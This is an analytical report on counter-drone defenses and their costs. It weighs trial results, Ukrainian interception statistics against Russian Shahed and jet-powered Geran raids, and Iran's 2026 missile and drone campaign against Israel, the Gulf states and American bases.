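In the best-known trial, on August 26, 2025, the Leonidas microwave weapon faced 61 drones at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, with Army observers present. Its maker, Epirus (2025), reported that it disabled all 61 across five scenarios, 49 of them with one pulse. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) describes the 49 as small quadcopters similar to commercial ones. According to New Atlas, one of the smaller scenarios had two groups of three drones approaching from opposite directions. In another, an audience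 member chose which of two drones should fall first, and in a third, the crew dropped a single drone into a marked safe zone.

The 61 out of 61 result amounts to only 13 trials, because 49 of the drones succeeded or failed together and count as one. It is therefore not four times as strong as the Stryker's 15 out of 15. A weapon that works only 80 percent of the time would pass all 13 trials about once in twenty attempts.

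The formation used in the demonstration also suited the weapon. A mass raid of Gerans, each on its own route, might put only one or two drones inside any pulse. The pulse also spreads as it travels, so a drone twice as far away receives about a quarter of the energy. Larger aircraft with better-shielded electronics would need more energy to disable. The Army had already given Epirus a $43.6 million contract in July 2025, as Unmanned Airspace reports, and prototypes have since moved into operational evaluation, which would provide better evidence than the demonstration.

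### Jamming, and what autonomy takes away from it

Defenders can jam a drone's control link or the satellite signals it navigates by, or they can spoof either one by sending a false signal in its place.

The Congressional Budget Office gives jammers that attack the control link a range of one to two miles if fixed and about 550 yards if handheld. A small drone that loses its link typically flies home, goes to a preset point or hovers. A jammer that floods a whole band with noise affects every drone using that band, so there is no fixed limit on how many it can engage, and each engagement costs only electricity. A jammer that attacks one drone's channel must stay on that drone until it succeeds, and meanwhile it can't engage drones on other frequencies. Jamming also takes time to work, which may be long enough for the drone to finish its mission.

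Jamming the control link works only if the drone needs that link. Suppose a jammer reaches three kilometers and a drone's software can lock onto a target from one kilometer. The pilot loses control two kilometers before the drone can lock on, so the jamming works. If better cameras and software extend the lock to four kilometers, the drone no longer needs its pilot by the time it enters the jammed zone. Drones like the V2Us without modems choose their own targets and never need a pilot.

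Fiber-optic drones also resist jamming, without needing autonomy, because the pilot's commands travel down a thin cable. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that they make up about 10 percent of Ukraine's drone production and that Russian use may have reached 15 to 30 percent in some sectors.

Jammers that block a drone's control signals and receivers that detect those signals both fail against a drone that flies without a radio link. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that such receivers can detect a drone up to about 2.5 miles away, but only if it transmits.

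Several defenses that don't rely on impact or explosives survive this change:

- **Satellite jamming and spoofing** still work on drones that navigate by satellite. CSIS reports that Ukraine has leaned on electronic warfare to make Shaheds less accurate, since it could not shoot them all down. Russia has responded with Chinese-made antennas that resist jamming, and drones that compare the ground with stored maps don't need the satellite signal at all. A Geran pushed off course also still carries its warhead, so spoofing protects a power station better than the houses near it.
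- **Control-link jamming** regains some value against the newer Gerans that a distant pilot steers through relayed video, at least until the pilot hands over to the drone.
- **Blinding the camera** should matter more as drones rely on images. Smoke and fog degrade cameras, and HELIOS includes a dazzler for use against sensors. Published trials of this against autonomous drones are scarce.
- **Microwaves** attack the electronics whatever the guidance. Epirus reported disabling a fiber-optic drone at a government test site in December 2025.

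The Congressional Budget Office also lists mesh screens, which cost less than $400,000 and can shield a hangar. They don't suit large areas, and a coordinated group of drones could breach them.

### Guns and shells that burst near the target

An ordinary shell has to hit a drone, whereas a proximity-fused shell explodes when it passes close by. Suppose a drone covers one square meter as seen from the gun, a fused shell destroys it from up to two meters away, and the gun's shots scatter evenly over 100 square meters at that distance. An ordinary shell then has a 1 percent chance of hitting the drone. A fused shell only has to pass through a circle of about 12.6 square meters, which gives it a 12.6 percent chance of destroying the drone. For a 90 percent chance of a kill, the crew must fire about 230 ordinary shells or 18 fused ones. Before reloading, a gun with 750 rounds, like the Pantsir's,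 could therefore engage three drones with ordinary shells or about 40 with fused ones.

The argument that guns can cope with saturation leaves out that number, which depends heavily on aim. If the sight points slightly wrong, the whole burst goes wide, and extra shells hardly help.

Weather affects guns less than it affects lasers, particularly if radar directs the guns, but guns can only hit drones that come close. Shells that miss fall to the ground, which restricts the use of guns over cities. Better aiming adds costs that aren't included in the price of a shell.

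Less public trial data is available for guns than for lasers. The U.S. Army already mounts 30-millimeter cannon on anti-drone trucks, and The Defense Post mentions a February 2026 test in which it fired a proximity-fused round from an Apache helicopter. The stronger evidence comes from combat. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* summarizes a RUSI study that found that dispersed short-range teams, massed in depth behind the front and the borders, now counter most Geran drones. Ukraine also uses helicopters and propeller aircraft with machine guns. Its F-16 pilots fire their 20-millimeter cannon to save missiles, but they must approach a small, slow target at high speed, and fragments from the exploding drone can hit the jet.

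### Guided rockets and Coyote

The APKWS laser-guided rocket costs about $35,000 complete and steers toward laser light that a crew holds on the target. It is far more accurate than an unguided rocket, but cloud between the laser and the drone can make it miss. A British Typhoon fighter can carry 14 of them in addition to its missiles. Those 14 cost about $490,000, half the price of one AMRAAM. At a hypothetical kill probability of 0.7, they would destroy about ten drones.

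In a trial that BAE Systems funded and announced in April 2026, a Typhoon jet hit a stationary ground target on a range with one APKWS rocket. This tested whether the rocket works with the aircraft, not how well it hits drones. Combat use is stronger evidence, and American jets have fired APKWS at Houthi drones. Ukrainian F-16s had the rockets by late 2025. However, the often-quoted total of more than 325 Houthi drones destroyed between January 2024 and early 2025 covers all coalition weapons, and more than a third of those drones may have been on the ground.

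The rocket's price also excludes the cost of the aircraft that fires it. A RUSI report by Justin Bronk found that Ukraine's Western fighters had destroyed well over 2,500 drones, but were flying more hours than the fleet could sustain. Bronk would reserve the jets for cruise missiles and other targets that cheap weapons can't reliably stop.

Coyote, a small interceptor made by Raytheon, does not need an aircraft to launch it. The U.S. Army launches it from vehicles and ground pallets and uses radars to guide it. Ukraine's much cheaper interceptor drones work on the same principle. The War Zone's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills* gives the American combat record, but calculating a kill probability also requires the number of launches. In Defense Daily's *Gainey Touts Coyote In Countering Group 3 Drones*, the head of the Pentagon's counter-drone office called Coyote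 critical in two regional commands and said that stand-alone systems had generally done poorly.

A newer, reusable version of the Coyote may ease the shortage of interceptors. In a February 11, 2026 statement carried by ASDNews (*Raytheon's Non-Kinetic Coyote Variant Defeats Multiple Drone*, 2026), Raytheon said that a Coyote with a "non-kinetic" payload, reportedly a microwave device, had defeated several swarms during an Army exercise and that crews then recovered it for reuse. If each one survived ten flights, 100 would do the work of 1,000 single-use interceptors, though crews would still need time to recover and relaunch them during a raid.

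### Paying for enough of them

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a layered defense for one American base five miles square would cost $74 million to buy and $5 million a year to maintain. It would include 4 radars, 12 radio detectors with jammers, 4 interceptor systems and 16 handheld jammers, and the equipment would last four or five years. A full company of extra soldiers to run it would add $6.6 million a year. Jammers alone would cost about $13 million, but they would leave the base open to drones without a radio link.

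The government's database lists 824 bases, so the full package for all of them would cost about $61 billion, and some bases are too large for one package. The estimate assumes ideal conditions for every system, includes no lasers or microwaves, and covers drones smaller than a Geran. Even under ideal conditions, the Congressional Budget Office acknowledges, a large enough attack could overwhelm the package.

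Think tanks mostly criticize how slowly weapons leave the laboratory. CNAS (2025), which published Pettyjohn and Campbell's warning about massed Chinese drones, analyzed defense budgets and found that the Pentagon had funded both old and new counter-drone weapons, but it still expected such drones to pose an unavoidable threat to American forces. CSIS urged Western governments to try lasers in Ukraine and named the Stryker version as a candidate, but the Army scrapped those prototypes. The planned successor has only 30 kilowatts of power. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* blames bureaucracy more than technology for the many lasers that never get past the prototype stage.

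Contract sizes suggest that the Army has more confidence in Coyote missiles than in lasers. The Pentagon's joint laser program, which started in July 2026 with $86 million, has a ceiling of $847 million. The Coyote contract of September 2025 allows for $5.04 billion through 2033, including launchers and radars.

Rules also slow deployment in the United States. The Pentagon's inspector general counted more than 20 separate documents on using counter-drone weapons there and found that the approval paperwork differed drastically between the services (*Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026).

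Sources disagree about whether supply can meet demand. The Congressional Budget Office thinks existing manufacturers can meet it without price rises, and cites 135 companies that responded to one Pentagon request. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that buyers in Europe and the Middle East already face shortages of APKWS rockets. Both can be true, since a company may have a product to offer but be unable to deliver thousands of rockets. Buyers have also lacked a common way to compare products. Project Flytrap 5.0, a multinational exercise in Lithuania that evaluated more than 20 counter-drone systems, was the first to apply the Pentagon's new shared test standards, according to MeriTalk.

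## Evidence from Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine

Ukraine's air force reports each day how many drones Russia launched and how many the defenders stopped. These reports go back to 2022, and researchers can use them to test whether the share of drones that get through climbs steeply once raids pass a certain size, which trials against a few dozen targets can't show. However, the reports come from one side in the war, and Ukrainian agencies count in different ways.

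### Who counts, and what counts as stopped

Analysts who appear to confirm one another mostly rely on the same Ukrainian air force reports. CSIS used the air force's social media posts, compiled by Petro Ivaniuk. Welsch keeps a database of strikes on civilian targets but also takes launch totals from the air force in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV*, a newsletter that Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation helps publish.

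Ukraine's interception rate depends on which drones are counted and what counts as destroyed. For October 2026, the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives 6,473 Shahed-type drones launched and 4,859 destroyed, or 75 percent. The destroyed total includes drones stopped by electronic warfare as well as by guns and missiles, although a jammed drone can still come down on a house. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 drones intercepted, because it adds two types that Russia uses largely as decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya. The difference of 2,284 is almost a third of the ministry's total. If the defenders stopped nine in ten of the Gerberas and Parodiyas launched, the combined rate for the month was about 79 percent.

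A third tally, by the blogger Owl Insight (2026) in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, is lower than both. It adds up the air force's daily reports on night raids and gives about 5,980 launches in October, fewer than the number of drones the ministry says the defenders destroyed. The daily reports probably omit many drones that Russia launched by day or used near the front.

Decoys are also hard to count because analysts disagree about whether the Gerbera is one. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) calls it a decoy in one passage and a one-way attack drone in others. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2025) put decoys at about 40 percent of launches in October 2025 and counted most Gerberas among them. For March 2026 Welsch put decoys at 37 percent, but this time he counted Gerberas with the Shaheds, so the two figures are not comparable.

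The air force also reports how many places the drones struck, which is a partial check on the interception rate. In October 2025 it reported 979 strike locations and 1,077 drones not stopped. In March 2026 it reported 515 locations and 671 drones not stopped, so about a quarter of the drones that got through that month hit none of the reported locations. Some may have been decoys, and others may have crashed.

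According to Owl Insight, Russia's defense ministry reported destroying 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026 but publishes no number for those that got through, so its figures can't be used to calculate an interception rate.

### Launches and interception rates since 2022

CSIS counts more than 14,700 one-way attack drones from September 28, 2022, to December 28, 2024, over half of them in the last four months. Its brief on Russia's Shahed campaign puts the weekly average at about 130 before September 2024 and the peak, six months later, at about 1,100. Monthly launches reached almost 6,300 in July 2025 and about 7,500 in May 2026. (The Hudson Institute's total for that May, more than 8,000, is higher, perhaps because it includes drones that the nightly reports leave out.)

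Single raids also grew. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* describes a raid of 728 drones and 13 missiles on the night of July 9, 2025. On March 23 and 24, 2026, Russia launched 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours, which Welsch calls the largest wave of the war up to then.

The reported interception rate fell during 2025 and rose again in early 2026. Welsch puts it at 97 percent in February 2025 and between 80 and 87 percent for about a year after that. CSIS's figures for the peak weeks of early 2025, about 110 hits from 1,100 launches, imply about 90 percent, so the starting point is uncertain. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) gives 80.2 percent for December 2025 and 90 percent for March 2026. The table lists months with both a launch count and an interception rate. Its figures up to July come from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's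 monitor, including *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026), and those for November come from Owl Insight.

| Month | Drones launched | Reported stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 90% | 671 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | about 570 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82.3% | 1,137 |

### Testing the saturation prediction

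Saturation does not appear to explain the fall in Ukraine's interception rate during 2025, as launches grew. Ukraine stopped about 4,200 drones in October 2025 but at least 5,000 in July 2025, so its crews had not reached a fixed monthly limit in October. By March 2026, Russia was launching about 1,160 more drones a month than in October, yet about 400 fewer got through. In July 2026, launches and the interception rate both fell, whereas saturation predicts that the rate rises when launches fall.

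Monthly totals are a weak test of saturation, because a defense saturates within an hour or so. Nights within one month are easier to compare, since the defenders have roughly the same equipment throughout. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) found an average interception rate of 87 percent for February 2026, and the rate never fell below 89 percent on the four nights when Russia sent around 400 drones. Welsch also found no drop in the two record waves of March. The defenders did better against the additional daytime waves than against those at night.

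These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of raid size because Russian planners don't vary it at random. They choose each raid's size and target, and the weather in which to launch it. In February the share of drones stopped varied between 72 and 94 percent, depending on the type of attack and the region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small raids go to cities near the border, where crews have time to stop 70 percent of the drones, and large raids go to targets deep inside the country, where crews stop 93 percent. Large raids would then look easier to stop, even if adding drones to any given raid lowered the share stopped.

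National figures can also hide local saturation. The 982 weapons in the March raid arrived at an average of about 41 an hour across a large country. One city's guns could have had too little time to engage every target without much effect on the national interception rate. The nightly data make it unlikely that raids of 400 to 1,000 weapons a day overwhelmed the Ukrainian defense as a whole in early 2026. They don't show the saturation threshold for any one city, which Ukraine has good reason not to publish.

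The share of drones stopped rose from 80 percent in December to 90 percent in March, when launches set a record. Ukraine's defense ministry credited new air defense systems and improvements to proven ones, and the kill figures support this explanation. In February, interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the drones destroyed. If they had the same share in March, they destroyed about 1,900, and all other means together about 3,900. In October, before Ukraine deployed interceptor drones in large numbers, all means together had stopped about 4,200. Total kills therefore rose by about 1,600, less than the estimated number destroyed by interceptors, although interceptors surely shot down some drones that guns would otherwise have destroyed.

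Added capacity is the best explanation for most of the improvement. A larger share of decoys could also have raised the rate, and the changed definition of a decoy makes this impossible to rule out. However, strike locations fell from 18 percent of launches to 8 percent, which decoys alone would explain only if the armed share of Russia's launches had fallen by more than half. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) reports that Russia planned to build 60,000 strike drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, so more than half of planned output was still armed.

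### Interceptor drones

Most Ukrainian interceptors are electric propeller drones, many with four rotors. One of the best known, the STING made by Wild Hornets, costs around $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). An operator flies the interceptor toward the target using a camera. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no antidote to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that onboard computers with some machine vision then guide it through the last stretch, so operators need less skill.

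Ukraine began using interceptors in growing numbers at the end of 2025. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that combat flights rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March. By the end of May, interceptors accounted for 40 percent of the Shaheds shot down, according to Beskrestnov's estimate in Militarnyi's *Commander-in-Chief* (2026). In early June, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed a higher share, crediting interceptors with most of the kills.

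Success per launch, the α that Randow and colleagues needed for their simulations, can't be calculated from a share of kills alone, but the published figures put loose limits on it. Ukraine could fire 15 interceptors at $2,300 each against a $35,000 Geran and still spend less than Russia had, leaving aside crews and sensors. President Zelensky said in March that Ukrainian companies could produce 2,000 interceptors a day, or 60,000 a month. Forty percent of May's kills would be roughly 2,700 drones, so Ukraine could have used more than 20 interceptors per kill without exceeding that capacity, though the true number is probably far lower.

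Ukraine could build about eight interceptors for every drone that Russia launched in May. The Snake Island Institute claims in a Ukrainian report on air defense that an attacker can almost always send more threats than the defender can afford to stop, but this looks wrong for propeller-driven drones in 2026. To use its interceptors, Ukraine still needs trained crews close enough to each drone's path and a sensor to locate it.

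Meduza describes a network of radars, day and night cameras, and microphones that detect and track the Geran-2 by the sound of its piston engine. CSIS counts tens of thousands of acoustic sensors. Interceptor crews can do little without this network's data. The gun layer uses the same warnings, so the two layers are less independent than they look.

### Mobile teams and gun-armed aircraft

Interceptor crews belong to a wider force of mobile teams that also use machine guns, anti-aircraft cannon and shoulder-fired missiles. Ukraine needs many of these teams because, as RUSI analyst Justin Bronk explains, each covers a small area, so a given drone is very unlikely to pass within reach of a given team. The teams that stop most Gerans are therefore spread through deep belts behind the border and the front. Their ammunition is cheap enough for sustained use, and they save scarce missiles for cruise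 and ballistic missiles, but they require many people.

Many weak layers of air defense can together stop most drones. In a hypothetical case where each belt destroys 5 percent of the drones that cross it, 45 belts would stop 90 percent. A drone bound for a city near the border crosses only a few belts. This may be one reason why, in Welsch's data for March 2026, the Kharkiv region, next to Russia, had 26 days with reported damage and the Kyiv region had eight, although Russia may also have aimed more drones at Kharkiv.

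Bronk considers helicopters and volunteer-flown propeller aircraft with machine guns much more efficient against Geran-2s and Gerberas than fighter jets, whose flying hours are limited. He gives no kills per flying hour for either group, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Russia has begun to attack the teams themselves. In early April, pilots used live video to steer Geran-2s in attacks on mobile units near Poltava. If such attacks became common, the number of defenders would fall during a raid, and most of the leakage models don't account for that.

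### Jet-powered Gerans

By the spring of 2026, Russia was losing so many propeller drones that it turned to faster ones. Its first jet-powered model, the Geran-3, reached the military in early 2025. Meduza describes it as a Geran-2 with a small Chinese turbojet, about twice as fast but with a shorter range and a smaller warhead. The later Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 kilometers an hour, compared with about 185 for the Geran-2.

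A faster drone is harder to stop at every stage of an interception. A crew with time for three attempts at a Geran-2 may manage only one against a jet, and an interceptor slower than its target can't catch up after a miss. Microphones tuned to a piston engine may not recognize a jet. A drone that flies three times as fast also spends a third as long within reach of each gun. In the example with 45 belts, if the risk at each belt also falls to a third, the defense stops 53 percent of the jets instead of 90 percent.

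The actual fall was about that size, though the match is partly luck because the 5 percent was invented. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026) gives 180 jet-powered drones for all of 2025 and 1,400 from January to mid-June 2026. Harasym and colleagues count about 1,500 in July alone. The rows below come from different tallies, so the launch figures are not strictly comparable.

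| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share shot down |
|---|---|---|
| August | about 2,500 by August 29 | at most 58% |
| September | no figure | 55% |
| October | about 4,050 | 66% |
| November | 2,809 | 73% |
| November 22–28 | about 1,100 | 77% |

The August launch figure is Beskrestnov's, from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*. The August rate is calculated from that figure and the 1,460 kills in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026). The September rate comes from *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). The October launches are calculated from the official kills and rate, and the November figures are Owl Insight's. The last row comes from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), which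 also reports that 255 jet drones got past the defenders that week, compared with roughly 70 drones of all other types.

Owl Insight's numbers imply that Ukraine stopped 89 percent of drones other than jets in November, the same as its overall rate in April, before jets were common. Almost all of the decline in the overall rate, from 90 percent in June to 82 percent in November, therefore comes from Russia's shift toward jets. Russia launched about 1,100 fewer drones in November than in May, yet more got through than in any month from March to July for which a figure is available.

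Ukraine is trying to restore the cheap layer of its air defenses. By late August it had field-tested four interceptors against jet-powered drones. The Alexa Spatium, a jet-powered interceptor that crews can recover if it finds no target, entered service on August 21. An engineer on one of the interceptor programs told the Kyiv Independent that faster prototypes cost little more than existing models, though the engineer has an incentive to be optimistic. On September 3, *Production of Interceptors for Jet-Powered "Shaheds" Must Be Accelerated* (President of Ukraine, 2026) still described the new weapons as prototypes.

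The kill rate rose by more than 20 percentage points between September and late November, but it doesn't show which weapons were responsible. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that stopping one jet-powered Geran costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. If Ukraine had used one $2,300 interceptor for each of the 2,062 it shot down in November, the total cost would have been under $5 million. If it had used a $450,000 missile for a tenth of them and interceptors for the rest, the total would have been about $97 million. A rising kill rate could mean that the cheap layer of defense is recovering, or that Ukraine is spending missiles it will need later in the winter.

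Russia also pays more, since a jet-powered Geran costs several times as much as the old model, according to estimates reported by Meduza. Russia's output of jet drones is uncertain. Euromaidan Press gives up to 500 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month and Welsch gives around 3,000, both citing Ukrainian intelligence. The higher figure fits the number of launches better. According to Zoria, Zelensky said that captured Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

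This sequence limits how well any month's interception rate can predict later ones. The 90 percent rate in spring 2026 was a good measure of Ukraine's defense against the drones Russia was then using, but Russia stopped relying on those drones because so many were being intercepted.

### The cost of each target struck

CSIS estimated that Russia spent $350,000 on Shaheds for each target struck. It assumed a unit cost of $35,000 and found that about 90 percent of the drones failed to reach their targets, so Russia launched ten for each target struck. This figure is the attacker's cost per leaker, from the discussion of cost ratios, for drones launched up to December 2024. By the same method, the cheapest missile, the Kh-22 cruise missile, cost about $1 million per target.

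The comparison favors the drone only if every hit counts equally. A Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds of explosive and a Shahed about 110, so Russia paid roughly $450 for each pound of explosive that arrived by missile and $3,200 for each pound that arrived by drone. CSIS makes this point itself, and also notes that its data didn't separate Shaheds from decoys, so more than one in ten armed drones may have hit their targets.

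The cost of a hit depends on the defense. Assuming each drone launched cost $35,000, Russia spent about $190,000 per location struck in October 2025 and about $440,000 in March 2026. Both figures are too high because many of the drones were cheaper decoys, but the cost per hit more than doubled in five months, which gives Russia a strong reason to look for another weapon.

On this measure, jets make sense for Russia if they exceed conventional Shaheds by a smaller factor in price than in their chance of getting through. According to official October rates, 34 percent of jets and 11 percent of conventional Shaheds got through, so a jet was the better buy if it cost less than about three times as much. According to Owl Insight's November figures, the break-even price had fallen to about two and a half times as much. If jets cost several times as much as a Geran-2, they may already cost more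 per hit, although they may also force Ukraine to use more expensive interceptors.

### Ballistic missiles

Ukraine intercepts a far smaller share of ballistic missiles than of drones. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* puts the ballistic missile interception rate at 10.2 percent for 2026, compared with over 85 percent for drones in many periods. Its count of 167 ballistic missiles since January 1 is doubtful, because the article mentions the NATO summit in July and Welsch counts 160 in February and March alone (118 and 42).

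Other counts give higher but still low rates. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) reports an average of 37 percent for the first quarter and 17 percent for April, and Welsch gives 28 percent for July. The trend since then supports CSIS. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions from September through November.

The decline happened because Russia made its missiles dive more steeply toward their targets and Ukraine ran short of Patriot interceptors. In its review of July's strikes, Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine shot down only two of 36 ballistic missiles in the last two large attacks, and attributes this to the shortage. The shortage can explain the result without saturation, because even a single missile gets through when the launcher is empty.

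Far fewer ballistic missiles than drones get through, but each does much more damage. In July, by Welsch's figures, about 90 ballistic missiles and 640 drones got past the defenses. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) puts the destructive power of a ballistic or cruise missile at up to ten times that of a drone, so the 90 missiles may have done more harm than the 640 drones. Welsch attributes 28 percent of that month's destruction to drones, down from around 40 percent in 2025. Russia launched fewer drones in July than in June, but the amount of explosive that reached Ukraine doubled.

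## Evidence from missile and drone attacks in the Middle East

Ukraine has faced drone raids almost every night for years, with limited means of hitting the launch sites. Iran's campaigns were shorter, relied more on ballistic missiles, and met opponents who could bomb the launchers. These campaigns are better evidence of how fast a defender uses up its best interceptors and how much it gains by destroying weapons before launch.

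### Three earlier campaigns

Iran first attacked Israel directly on the night of April 13, 2024. Israel's military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, and said that it and its partners stopped 99 percent of them. Jordan shot down drones that crossed its territory, according to JINSA. No drone or cruise missile reached Israel, so the few weapons that got through were ballistic missiles. A former financial adviser to Israel's military chief estimated that the night's defense cost $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

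The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. They usually sent a few weapons at a time, so the defenders had to worry more about running out of interceptors than about being overwhelmed by a single attack. In January 2025 the U.S. Navy disclosed that its ships had fired 120 Standard Missile-2s and 80 Standard Missile-6s in about 15 months. These cost about $660 million, at $2 million per Standard Missile-2 and $5.3 million per Standard Missile-6. No Houthi weapon hit an American warship, but the Houthis attacked about 100 merchant ships over the same period and sank two.

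By Israel's count, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones in the Twelve-Day War of June 2025. More than 30 missiles hit built-up areas or important sites, while only one drone struck a house. The United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 Standard Missile-3s, according to CSIS. Replacing them would cost about $4.6 billion at the prices Cancian and Park used, or about $3 billion if the Standard Missile-3s were the older, cheaper kind. Israel also used its own interceptors.

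Distance probably explains much of Israel's success against drones. A propeller-driven Shahed needs more than five hours to fly the 1,000 kilometers from Iran, which gives fighter pilots several chances to find it. But a Shahed can cross the Persian Gulf in about an hour.

### What Iran launched in 2026 and what got through

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in return. Russia often launches 700 weapons in a day, a rate Iran matched for only two or three days, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Later in March, JINSA put the total at about 3,770 drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and 28 cruise missiles, fired at more than a dozen countries.

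JINSA argues that Iran spread its fire too widely to overwhelm any one defense. The fire was less scattered than the number of countries attacked suggests. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had detected 1,006 weapons by March 3. That was about two-fifths of everything Iran had launched.

Some Gulf states reported interception rates of 80 to 90 percent, and JINSA gives more than 90 percent for the whole region. Most of these figures come from the states, and the United States has not verified them. CSIS could not tell whether the Gulf totals included American interceptions. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only the number of weapons they stopped, so their interception rates are unknown.

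The UAE's figures are the most detailed. According to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026), the country had detected 1,475 drones by March 10 and intercepted 1,385 of them, or 94 percent. The other 90 fell on its territory. It also destroyed 241 of 262 ballistic missiles. Of the rest, 19 fell into the sea and two hit land.

A rough test for saturation is whether a larger share of drones gets through when more arrive. On February 28, the first day, the UAE detected 209 drones and failed to intercept 14, or 7 percent, by Binnie's account. On March 10 it detected only 35, but nine, or 26 percent, fell inside the country, the opposite of what saturation predicts. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, because at the earlier rate only two or three would have got through. The later drones may have flown lower, or the defenders may have lost radars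 or started to save ammunition. At about the same time the UAE stopped publishing interceptions and reported only detections, so outsiders cannot tell whether the higher leakage lasted. As in Ukraine, national totals could also hide saturation at a single base or port.

JINSA counts more than 180 hits by drones and more than 90 by ballistic missiles, and concludes that drones outperformed every other Iranian weapon. That is true of total hits, but JINSA's own figures give drones a slightly lower hit rate per weapon launched, about 5 percent compared with 6 percent for ballistic missiles. Drones look cheaper per hit. At JINSA's price of $50,000 to $70,000 per drone, Iran spent $1.0 million to $1.5 million per drone hit. Ballistic missiles at $1 million apiece would have cost about $17 million per hit, although each carries a much heavier warhead.

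Interception rates for ballistic missiles also became harder to interpret. More than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, which scatter 24 to 80 small bombs over several miles. An interceptor has to hit such a missile before it re-enters the atmosphere, or the bombs may fall anyway. Israeli officials reportedly admitted that they let some bombs fall to save interceptors. The share of missiles that hit populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent between March 13 and 22. Israel faced far fewer missiles by then, so saturation cannot explain the increase.

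Ships fared worst. By late March, 14 of the 26 weapons known to have been aimed at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz had hit. Patriot batteries can protect a port but not every tanker sailing to it, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that attackers will exploit such gaps.

By the summer, CSIS counted 13 Americans killed, along with around 40 people in Israel and at least 30 in the Gulf states. One strike on the headquarters of the U.S. Fifth Fleet in Bahrain did about $200 million of damage. The Washington Post identified 228 damaged structures on American bases, and most of those that CSIS examined were unusable, but CSIS found little evidence that the damage restricted American operations. Commanders had moved many people out and put others under cover, which kept American casualties low.

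Defenders also shot down friendly aircraft. On March 1, during the heaviest Iranian fire, Kuwaiti crews destroyed three American F-15E fighters. None of the leakage models includes such losses, which probably rise with the number of drones in the air because crews have more objects to identify and less time for each.

### Drones against radars

Iran damaged radars and communications equipment at seven American military sites. The most expensive target was an early-warning radar at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, worth about $1.1 billion. A Hoover Institution essay attributes the damage to cheap drones. The price of that radar would buy more than 15,000 drones at $70,000 each, although the radar may not have been destroyed. JINSA thinks that drones reached several of these sites because sensors designed to watch high altitudes cannot reliably detect a low-flying Shahed.

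Radar losses also make ballistic missiles harder to stop, because poor tracking may force crews to fire more interceptors at each one. For example, a battery with 120 interceptors can engage 60 missiles if good tracking lets it fire two at each. If losing its radar means it must fire three, it can engage only 40, even with all its interceptors intact. Replacement radars are scarce because the United States has received only 13 of the type that guides THAAD. JINSA recommends radar aircraft, which can look down on low-flying drones and move out of danger. Iran hit an American E-3 radar plane in March, so these aircraft need protection too.

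### What the defenders fired at drones

According to CSIS, the defenders generally kept their Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles and used aircraft and short-range ground defenses against drones. American forces also had Coyote interceptors, APKWS rockets and Anduril's reusable Roadrunner interceptors, but not enough of them.

CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes the campaign as saturation waves meant to make defenders use expensive interceptors on cheap drones. Drones made up 71 percent of the weapons it recorded in the first week. Iran may well have had that aim, but records of which weapons the defenders used suggest that it mostly failed to make them use Patriots on drones. Most of the Patriot and THAAD shortage came from defending against ballistic missiles, which made up less than a third of Iran's launches.

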